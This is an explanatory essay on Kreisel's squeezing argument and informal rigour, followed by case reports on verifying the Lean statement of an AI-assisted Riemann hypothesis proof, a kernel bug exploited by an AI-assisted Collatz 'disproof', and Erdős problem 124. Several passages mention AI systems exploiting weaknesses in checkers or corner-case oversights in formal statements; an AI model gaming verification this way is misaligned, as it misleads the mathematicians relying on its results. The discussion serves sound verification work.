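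Turing gives a second version for anyone uneasy about counting states of mind. The person does one step at a sitting, leaves a note that explains how to do the next step and write the next note, then goes away and forgets everything. The note, which is only a string of symbols, replaces the state of mind.

Turing wrote that all arguments that his machines capture computation were "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition" and therefore rather unsatisfactory mathematically. But each of his appeals is small. A reader unsure whether Turing machines capture computation can still judge from experience whether long sums need two-dimensional paper. Someone who doubts the conclusion also has to say which step fails. Dershowitz and Gurevich, who consider this by far the strongest argument for the thesis, find it debatable that the number of states of mind is finite. They also ask how anyone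 can be sure that strings of symbols can represent every elaborate data structure a computation might use.

### Several definitions of the same functions

Turing proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church's definition allows, although the two definitions look very different. Post, Stephen Kleene and Andrei Markov also formalized the informal idea of computability, and proofs show that all of these definitions are equivalent.

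Dershowitz and Gurevich think this is weak evidence. The agreement shows that the definitions describe a robust class of functions, but some computable functions might still lie outside it. They quote the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" The people who formalized computability might all have overlooked the same kind of procedure.

Logicians had made a similar mistake shortly before. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the *primitive recursive* functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. For some time people thought these were all the computable functions, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann found a computable function that is not primitive recursive.

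A short argument shows that such functions exist. Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, so a person can list the definitions of those that take a single number: f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. To compute g(5), the person looks up the definition of f₅, works out f₅(5) and adds 1. So g is computable, but it differs from f₅ at 5 and from every other fₙ at n.

The philosopher Peter Smith uses this example in *Squeezing arguments* (2010) against the view that nobody can prove anything about an informal concept. He says that the argument is a proof by any sane standard, and that textbooks call its conclusion a theorem even though "computable" has only its informal meaning there. An informal argument can therefore conclusively refute a proposed match.

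The same trick doesn't refute the Church–Turing thesis. To list the Turing machines that always give an answer, a person would have to separate them from the machines that run forever on some inputs, and Turing proved that no machine can do this in general. The trick would work only if people had a method for separating them that no machine could carry out, and nobody has produced one.

The proofs of equivalence were still useful, because they let an argument for one definition support all of them. Church already had two equivalent definitions when Post objected, but it was Turing's analysis that changed opinion. Church conceded that it made the link with the ordinary idea of computing immediately evident, and Kurt Gödel thought it had put the matter "beyond any doubt". Turing suggested that people who found his definition more convincing could treat the proof of equivalence as a justification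 of Church's.

### A proof from axioms

Kleene held that nobody could prove the thesis, because the original idea of computing is vague. Gödel, according to Church, thought that one might write down axioms stating the accepted properties of computation and work from those. Dershowitz and Gurevich do this with four postulates, which say roughly the following:

- An algorithm passes through a sequence of separate states, and each state determines the next, if there is one.
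- Each state is a mathematical structure, meaning a collection of objects with named functions on them. What happens depends only on how the objects are related.
- A fixed, finite list of expressions settles each step. If two states give these expressions the same values, the algorithm makes the same changes in both.
- At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable.

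Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b satisfies the third postulate, because each step depends only on a, b, the remainder when a is divided by b, and whether that remainder is zero. A step that replaces n by a tower of n exponents does not satisfy it, because the work it requires has no fixed limit, so an algorithm would have to spread that work over many steps. The fourth postulate prevents an algorithm from starting with a table of answers to a problem that no machine can solve.

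These postulates imply that an algorithm on whole numbers can compute only recursive functions. The derivation is ordinary mathematics that a proof assistant could check, but someone still has to judge whether every algorithm satisfies the postulates. Dershowitz and Gurevich accept this, and say that the continual verification Post asked for can now centre on the individual axioms. Their case for the second postulate, for example, is that mathematicians have long managed to represent every kind of static situation as a structure, which is a good track record but not a proof.

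The postulates also deliberately leave out some things that programmers call algorithms, including Rabin's test for prime numbers, which makes random choices, and the way computers route messages over the Internet. The thesis concerned only deterministic procedures that go one step at a time, so the theorem applies to an idea that people had already made more precise.

The axioms make disagreement more precise, because anyone who believes that some computable function is not recursive now has to name the postulate that its algorithm violates. They also highlight an easily missed assumption about how numbers represent other objects. Suppose someone numbers all Turing machines so that those that eventually stop get even numbers and the rest get odd ones. Turing's results imply that no program can tell from a machine's instructions whether it will stop, but a program could now tell from the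 last digit of the machine's number, because the numbering already encodes the answer. Dershowitz and Gurevich warn about such "malevolent" encodings and add conditions to exclude them.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel called careful reasoning about informal ideas *informal rigour*. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, trace the phrase to papers he published in 1967. He wrote that formal rigour consists in setting out rules and checking that a derivation follows them, and that it does not apply to the choice of the rules or concepts. He recommended making that choice by the old-fashioned method of analysing an intuitive notion and writing down its properties as precisely as possible, leaving out any doubtful ones. He never defined the method exactly, and Dean and Kurokawa report little consensus on how to characterize it. His best-known example,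 about logical validity, is much clearer.

The argument "Everyone admires someone, so there is someone whom everyone admires" is not valid. If we replace the people with the natural numbers and read "admires" as "is less than", the premise is true, because every number is less than some number, but the conclusion is false, because no number is greater than every number. An argument is *valid in virtue of its form* if no choice of objects, and no reading of words like "admires", makes its premises true and its conclusion false.

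Logicians have two formal versions of this idea for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". The first is *derivability*, which means that standard rules of proof lead from the premises to the conclusion. The second is *truth in all structures*, which means that no structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A structure is a set of objects together with a meaning for each name and predicate. Kreisel argued that every argument that meets the first standard is valid in the informal sense, and that every argument valid in the informal sense meets the second.

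| Step | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every derivable argument is intuitively valid | A judgment about each rule, then induction on the length of the derivation |
| 2 | Every intuitively valid argument holds in all structures | A judgment that each structure is a legitimate choice of objects and meanings |
| 3 | Every argument that holds in all structures is derivable | Gödel's completeness theorem |
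| 4 | The same arguments are derivable, intuitively valid and true in all structures | Follows from steps 1 to 3 |

The judgments in the first two steps are easy. For step 1, one rule of proof allows a step from "A and B" to "A", and no meanings of A and B make "A and B" true and "A" false. The other rules take a little more thought, but there are only a few of them. For step 2, if some structure makes an argument's premises true and its conclusion false, that structure provides a choice of objects and meanings that shows the argument is invalid, as the numbers did in the example about admiration.

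The squeeze is needed because truth in all structures might differ from the informal idea, though it looks like a restatement of it. A structure has a set as its domain, and in standard set theory there is no set of all sets. An argument might therefore hold in every structure and yet fail when read as being about all sets at once. The informal idea doesn't settle whether that reading should count, but the squeeze shows that it makes no difference. If an argument holds in every structure, then by step 3 it is derivable, so by step 1 it can't fail on any reading, including that one.

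Peter Smith's version of the argument has a weaker second step. He asks the reader to accept only that an argument is invalid if its premises are true and its conclusion false on some interpretation whose objects are the natural numbers. This is harder to doubt because it doesn't require any opinion about large sets. The third step then has to be stronger, but the usual proof of the completeness theorem establishes it, at least for languages without a sign for identity. In a language with that sign, the sentence "there are at least two things" is true whenever the objects are the natural numbers, but it is not derivable, so interpretations with finitely many objects have to be included too.

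A proof assistant could record nearly all of this argument. An author could introduce "intuitively valid" as an undefined symbol, state steps 1 and 2 as axioms, prove the completeness theorem and derive the conclusion. The kernel would accept the proof, and steps 1 and 2 would appear in its list of axioms. But the file would not define the symbol to mean what people mean by validity, so a reader would have to supply that meaning and then decide whether the two axioms were true.

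Two formalizers who translate the same problem may produce equivalent statements that are both wrong, because both aim at the intended meaning and may miss it in the same way. A squeeze also proves two formal statements equivalent, but one must allow nothing unintended and the other must leave out nothing intended. If the reader is right that both do so, the proof of equivalence rules out a shared error. The reader could judge a single statement in both directions, but each direction may be easier to judge with a different statement. For logical validity, the rules of proof plainly allow only valid arguments, but nobody can see at a glance that they allow all of them. It is easier to see that every structure counts as an interpretation than that no other interpretation matters.

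### Which informal idea the argument captures

The philosopher Hartry Field presented Kreisel's argument in 2008 as showing that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the technical one. Peter Smith thinks this claims too much, because people have no single intuitive notion of validity that is definite enough. For example, if "The cup contains some water" is true, then "The cup contains some H₂O molecules" must be true too, but many people would hesitate to call the inference logical. Classical logicians say that a contradiction entails everything, while relevance logicians object that the premises may have nothing to do with the conclusion.

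Smith therefore distinguishes three levels. People start with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. They sharpen these into the notion of validity in virtue of form, which is still informal but gives definite answers about water and contradictions. Kreisel's argument connects this second level to the third, the formal definitions. Smith points out that Kreisel himself explained intuitive validity as truth in all structures. A relevance logician who sharpened the initial ideas differently could accept every step of the argument and still object that it concerns the wrong notion.

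The question of what "can be computed" also has no definite answer before people have a theory, because it leaves open who or what does the computing and how long it may take. Smith thinks a squeezing argument can be given for computability too, but only after people have settled on the idealized notion of working through a symbolic algorithm.

This makes the achievement smaller but still surprising. The second-level idea of validity doesn't specify how large a collection of objects may be, yet the argument shows that it has an exact boundary. A formal definition can match an idea that isn't completely precise, but people first have to choose how to make the idea more precise, and that choice is partly a decision about what they want the word to mean.

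### Why few specifications allow a squeeze

A squeezing argument is possible for a program that sorts whole numbers. Suppose someone repeatedly takes the smallest number left in the input and writes it down. Anyone would accept the resulting list as sorted, so matching it is a sufficient condition for correct sorting. The finished specification, which covers order and repeated items, gives a necessary condition. One can prove that only the list this procedure produces meets the specification, so the two conditions coincide.

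But when the clinic sorts its patients by appointment date, the necessary and sufficient conditions no longer coincide. Suppose the staff would certainly accept a list in date order with patients alphabetical within each date, and would certainly reject one that had the dates out of order or left a patient out. If ten patients have appointments on the same day, the necessary condition allows 3,628,800 arrangements of them and the sufficient condition allows one. No theorem can close this gap, because the two conditions are different. Smith makes the same point about the word "tall": every man over seven feet is tall and no man under five feet is, but nothing forces the two limits to coincide. The clinic can close its gap only by deciding which arrangements it will accept.

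For a product that acts in the world, it is hard even to find a useful sufficient condition. The buyer of the refrigerator could easily list things that any acceptable refrigerator must do, but would find it much harder to write a formal description that only an acceptable refrigerator could meet.

Turing could also ignore practical limits that a specification usually has to cover. His computer has unlimited paper and time and never makes a mistake. Leaving out these limits made his idea of computation simple enough for such different definitions to agree on. The clinic, however, needs its list before the first patient arrives, and what counts as soon enough may depend on the staff, the day and the alternatives.

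Computability and validity were also worth an unusual amount of work, because mathematicians can use the two ideas for as long as they do logic. A company is unlikely to spend years analysing the idea behind one program, particularly if its requirements change every week. Kreisel remarked that the first examination of an informal notion almost always reveals unexpected ambiguities, and that the shock leads people to expect endless more. In many of the cases he knew, a few basic distinctions were enough. But he was writing about notions such as set and mechanical process, and there is little reason to expect the same of a payroll with thousands of pay rates.

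An incomplete squeeze can still help. Once the clinic has one condition that is certainly sufficient and another that is certainly necessary, software can search for lists that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. Nobody has yet decided these cases, and two versions of the same morning's appointments would be enough to show the staff what they had not specified.

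## A case report: checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released Lean code instead of a prose proof. The code came to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has no comments and contains some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

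Nobody could judge this proof by reading it, but software could check the steps, so whether mathematicians should accept the result depended largely on what the last line stated. The conditions for judging that line were about as good as they get, because mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis is, whereas the clinic in the sorting example had to decide what it wanted from its list. Still, the first version of the formal statement announced for Mathlib had a gap.

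### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1. There is exactly one way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except s = 1 so that it stays differentiable. At s = 1 it has no value, because it grows without limit as s approaches that point.

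The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros control how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. Thousands of published results rest on the assumption that the conjecture is true.

### The four criteria

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. They applied four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on the Xena blog eight days before the release.

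Buzzard was writing about a different set of results. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Some people thought the code guaranteed that those papers were right. Others thought it meant little, since Lean's kernel had recently had a bug and AI systems tend to exploit weaknesses in whatever test they face. Buzzard thought Lean code is important evidence, but that if an AI system wrote it, someone has to run certain tests first. For many results, including OpenAI's, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

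| Criterion | What the communities reported | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is correct | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | People |
| The library compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof | Software |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools matched the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Software |
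| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof | Software |

The evidence for the last three criteria is detailed and public, including logs that give some finishing times to the second. For the first criterion, the communities offer one sentence, which doesn't name the experts or explain what they did. Maier adds that community members read Mathlib's definitions by hand and found that they express the classical hypothesis. In the week after the release, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) claimed that no outsider had yet reported confirming the statement for this proof or for a Navier–Stokes proof that Alpöge released with a colleague on the same day. The joint statement contradicts that claim for the Riemann hypothesis.

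A better reason for confidence is that Alpöge did not write the statement he proved. He used Mathlib's version, which was public before he began. Mathlib's maintainers had checked it, according to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, and the people who wrote it had described in print what was wrong with their first attempt.

### The statement and the point s = 1

In Mathlib the hypothesis now reads, slightly simplified:

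`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2`

That is, if s is a zero of the zeta function, is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1, then its real part is ½. The formula has n + 1 because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. With n + 2 instead, the formula would not exclude −2 and would be false, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not ½.

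The meaning of the formal statement depends mostly on the definition of `riemannZeta`. Mathlib defines it through an integral, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The more obvious definition, the infinite sum, would not work because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that does not converge. The function would then be zero at s = ¾, for example, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to primes.

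Few readers could recognise Riemann's function in that integral, but they can rely on two theorems proved in Mathlib. One says that `riemannZeta` equals the sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and the other that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function defined on all complex numbers except 1 has both properties. A reader who accepts the two theorems therefore knows that `riemannZeta` has the right value at every point except s = 1, where the theorems don't determine its value.

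The first formal version of the hypothesis that Loeffler announced had a mistake at that point. It said, in effect, that if s is not a strictly negative even integer and ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is ½. A mathematician reading this on paper would see nothing wrong, because ζ(1) does not exist and so cannot be zero. But in Lean `riemannZeta 1` has a junk value, which is some particular number. If that number happened to be 0, then s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised this problem in a discussion after Buzzard posted about the work on Twitter.

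### How the junk value arises

At first nobody could say what the number was, because nobody had chosen it. It resulted from a junk value at an earlier stage of the construction, which has three steps:

1. Define a function Λ₀(s) by an integral that has a finite value for every complex number s.
2. Let Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
3. Let ζ(s) = Λ(s) · π^(s/2) / Γ(s/2), with a separate correction at s = 0. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial.

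At s = 1 the last term of step 2 is 1/0. This is undefined on paper, but Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so Λ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. The factor in step 3 is 1, because Γ(½) is the square root of π, so `riemannZeta 1` also equals Λ₀(1) − 1.

To find its size, one can look at what the convention removes. Close to s = 1, the true zeta function is approximately 1/(s − 1) + γ, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. After multiplication by the factor in step 3, the term that Lean replaces with 0 is approximately 1/(s − 1) + ½(γ + log 4π). The two infinite parts cancel on subtraction, which leaves

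γ − ½(γ + log 4π) = ½(γ − log 4π) ≈ ½(0.577 − 2.531) ≈ −0.98.

Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that the junk value assigned to ζ(1) is not zero. This means s = 1 does not satisfy the condition ζ(s) = 0, so the announced statement was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis after all. They still called the episode "somewhat embarrassing". The present version explicitly excludes s = 1, so readers don't need to know the junk value to understand it.

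An expert on the function wrote the faulty version, which suggests that knowing the mathematics is not enough. Two other mathematicians noticed the gap because they asked what Lean does at a point that number theorists normally ignore. One statement, particularly such a famous one, is not enough to infer an error rate. Few formal statements get a public discussion among specialists as soon as they are announced.

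Loeffler and Stoll also foresaw that an AI system searching for proofs might exploit an oversight in an uninteresting corner case, and that mathematicians might then believe it had settled the conjecture. If `riemannZeta 1` had been zero, mathematicians would probably have caught the error soon, because a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis a few lines long would have looked suspicious. An oversight that made the hypothesis too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because most mathematicians expect it to be true and a long proof could hide the step that used the oversight.

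### What Comparator guarantees

The third criterion was that readers who are satisfied with Mathlib's statement also need to know that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement, with the same underlying definitions. To check this, members of the community wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without a proof, then used a tool called comparator to match Alpöge's theorem against it.

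The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* calls the trusted file the challenge and the submitted file the solution. The tool collects every definition the challenge's statement depends on and checks that the solution uses identical ones. If anyone had changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` somewhere in the 17 million lines, the comparison would have failed. A successful run guarantees that the statements match, that the proof has been checked, and that the solution uses only axioms the user has approved.

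These guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, including that the user controls or trusts everything the challenge file imports, which here means Mathlib. The tool also doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended problem, so it would have matched a proof of the first announced version to that version in the same way.

The documentation requires an additional verifier, "potentially human", only for what it calls definition holes, where a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver supply a proposition and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. Whoever set the challenge expects "true" or "false", but the solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator will accept this answer, so somebody has to notice that it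 is useless. Alpöge's theorem had no such hole, because Mathlib's statement left him no definition to fill in.

### Sutherland's log and Robin's inequality

The fullest public record of the checks is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026). By the evening of the release, he had reported that every file compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel had replayed each of the 175,187 modules. The independent checker nanoda accepted the full proof in just under 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took about three and a quarter minutes, according to HeadTopics. A third, lean4lean, reached a computation limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

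The log records that Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official ones and found them identical, byte for byte. This check bears directly on the statement because an altered copy of Mathlib could have contained a different zeta function under the same name. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model helped to find the proof. This would be a weakness if the record depended on him alone, but dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export.

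HeadTopics also reports that Sutherland tested whether the proof yields other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier names one, Robin's inequality, which people obtained by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization. The result passed a complete comparator run. The inequality is

σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every whole number n > 5040,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that this holds for all such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. It fails at 5040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, while the right-hand side is about 19,237.

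Robin's inequality is useful because its statement involves no complex numbers and no zeta function. A reader needs to understand only divisors, logarithms and the constant γ, and the condition n > 5040 ensures that the logarithms don't take junk values. Even if `riemannZeta` had a fault that everybody had missed, the formal proof of the inequality would establish a fact about divisors, and by Robin's published theorem that fact implies the Riemann hypothesis.

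Someone still has to read the new statement, as the regress argument implies. But it shares few definitions with the first, so the same misunderstanding is unlikely to affect both.

Other equivalent statements would help in a similar way. In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich stated the hypothesis in Lean using the function η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, whose sum converges whenever the real part of s is positive. At s = 1 this function equals log 2, so the junk value never comes up. Loeffler and Stoll had not tried to prove the two versions equivalent when they published their paper.

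### The generalized hypothesis needs its own reading

Alpöge's library contains four further theorems on the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which replace the numerators in the zeta function's sum with a repeating pattern of coefficients called a character. The theorems do not cover the wider families of L-functions that mathematicians often include in the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

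The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. Anyone who relies on the other theorems has to read their statements too, and there are new ways for these to go wrong. Take the simplest character for the number 2, whose coefficients are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Its L-function is

ζ(s) · (1 − 1/2ˢ),

which is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. That happens at s = 2πi / log 2, a number with real part 0. If an author took Mathlib's wording of the classical hypothesis and merely replaced the zeta function with this one, the result would be false. Mathematicians avoid the problem by considering only zeros with real part between 0 and 1, or only characters that don't come from a smaller number in this way. Sutherland confirmed that all five theorems match the challenge file. Whether that file includes the right restrictions is for a number theorist to judge.

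### When the checker is wrong

A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows the opposite failure, in which the software accepts an invalid proof. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that had no unfinished steps.

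It exploited a bug in the way Lean's kernel handled one class of definitions, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after his report. They admit in the release notes that the bug worked even against comparator. The checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda.

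The Collatz disproof was invalid regardless of what its statement meant, and a correct checker would have rejected it. Engineers can fix this kind of failure by repairing the kernel and adding independent checkers, but neither step would have helped with the gap at s = 1.

Lean's developers have since verified the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation under which all the accepted theorems are true. "False" is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

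Bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The compilers for the two languages are unlikely to have the same bug. Both checkers accepted Alpöge's proof.

The two soundness proofs have formal statements of their own, which someone also has to check. That means judging whether the formal definition of "accepts" describes the program that people run, and whether "model" means what logicians mean by it. The theorem about con-ron also depends on a formal account of how Rust programs behave. In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities paraphrased these results as showing that the checkers cannot accept a false proof, which is itself a correspondence judgment.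 Checking these statements is worth the effort, though, because experts can do it once and rely on them for every later proof, whereas each new theorem comes with a new statement.

Some people had worried that AI agents would look for bugs in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to.

### The Kepler conjecture and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

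Earlier formal proofs also raised the question of what to read. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The referees could not fully certify it, and Hales turned to formal proof to convince the world that he was right (Computational Complexity, 2026). He and his collaborators finished the formal proof in 2014.

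Their formal statement does not mention density. It concerns any set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of balls of radius 1 that don't overlap. For each such set there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

A reader has to see why this expresses the conjecture. A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing the count by r³ gives the share of space that the balls fill, apart from those that stick out at the edge. That share is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, which leaves about 74%, the density of the grocer's pyramid.

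An audit of the proof by Hales's team also had to check that its parts fit together. The team did most of the work in one proof assistant, HOL Light, but proved one large classification in another, Isabelle. No single kernel checked both versions of that result, so people had to compare them. Alpöge's proof uses Lean throughout, so comparator could do the corresponding work automatically.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to check one of his theorems by formal proof. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), his finished argument had so many interacting parts that he was not certain it was correct. A group led by Johan Commelin completed the Lean proof in 2022. The final theorem is only a few lines long, but it depends on recent, highly abstract definitions that few mathematicians could check by reading.

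The team therefore added example files, which contain proofs that the main definitions behave as an expert would expect. The theorem claims that certain groups are zero, so a faulty definition that made every such group zero would have made the theorem trivial. An example of such a group that is not zero rules out that fault.

### The standing of the proof in early December 2026

Maier reports that some of the longest checks were still running on the morning of 22 November. Lean's official kernel had accepted every module separately but had not finished checking the full exported proof, and comparator had matched the statements but had not finished its own kernel checks. No checker had rejected the proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct.

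Other mathematicians have begun to make the argument readable. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that an unnamed team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. A proof of that length would be much easier to study, but readers would still have to make the same judgment about the statement.

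The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By 2 December it had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

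## Case reports of valid proofs and disputed problems: Erdős and Navier-Stokes

Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone announced a proof, so they knew what to compare the Lean statement with. Two other results by AI systems led to arguments about what the original problem was. One, from late 2025, answers a question by Paul Erdős about sums of powers, and the other, from September 2026, concerns the equations of fluid flow.

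### Erdős problem 124

Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of them in passing, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) points out that "open" on this site may only mean that an internet search found no solution. At the end of November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, had found a Lean proof of problem 124. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had run the system.

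The problem concerns sums of powers of a few different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. A sum may include any number of different powers of each base. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for instance, 15 is 1 + 3 (powers of 3) plus 4 plus 7. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is such a sum if the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

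Erdős had already published a harder version with three co-authors, in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in Google DeepMind's library of open problems in Lean, now has a separate formal statement for each version.

| | Version that Aristotle proved | Version in the 1996 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997 | Joint paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li |
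| Bases | At least 3, all different, fractions adding up to at least 1 | The same, and no factor above 1 common to all the bases |
| Powers one may use | All of them, starting with d⁰ = 1 | Only dᵏ and higher, where k is at least 1 |
| Question | Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of such powers? | The same question, for every such k |

The harder version doesn't allow the number 1. That looks like a detail, but with the 1s available the problem has a short solution:

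1. List the powers of all the bases in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.
2. Suppose that the powers listed so far add up to T and that one can make every number from 0 to T with them. If the next power, M, is at most T + 1, then adding M to each of those sums gives every number from M to M + T. One can now make everything from 0 to T + M.
3. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power not yet used. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), because M is the smallest unused power of any base.
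4. Adding this up over all the bases shows that T is at least M − 1 times the sum of the fractions. That sum is at least 1, so M is at most T + 1, and step 2 always works.

So one can make every whole number, not only the large ones. If the powers start at d¹ instead, the total in step 3 is smaller by 1 for each base, and the inequality in step 4 may fail. The bases 3, 4 and 7 then cannot make 15. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 have fractions that add to about 1.05, but without the 1s every sum of their powers is a multiple of 3.

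### Who noticed the difference

The discussion on the Lean community's chat server, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), records how people found out. Within an hour of the first post, Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm the statement before everyone went crazy. He added that the solution was very short, which is unlikely for most interesting problems. About two and a half hours later, Bloom wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. But he said the AI system had solved the easier of Erdős's two versions, and its solution appeared to have no bearing on the version in the original paper.

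The difference arose between the 1996 paper and the 1997 collections, not in Alexeev's translation into Lean. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Alexeev said he believed his Lean statement was faithful to the problem as the website gave it, or slightly stronger. Comparing the Lean code with the website would therefore not have revealed the difference, and finding it required knowledge of the 1996 paper.

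Terence Tao, who keeps a record of AI contributions to Erdős problems, describes the difference as a slip. In the passage that Mindplex quotes, he says that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion (the principle behind step 2). Nobody had noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle, which found the solution within hours.

Bloom was less sure that it was a slip. He thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The easy argument does not appear in the 1996 paper, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his three coauthors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have wanted to know the answer to the easier question. He died in 1996, so mathematicians have to decide for themselves which version they care about.

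Bloom also doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem in the thirty years it had been open. He had put it on the site and moved on. He considered it about as hard as competition problems, which AI systems were already good at.

### Problems 75 and 728

Feng and colleagues met the same difficulty on a larger scale. In December 2025 they gave 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a checker that also works in prose passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set 12 of these aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

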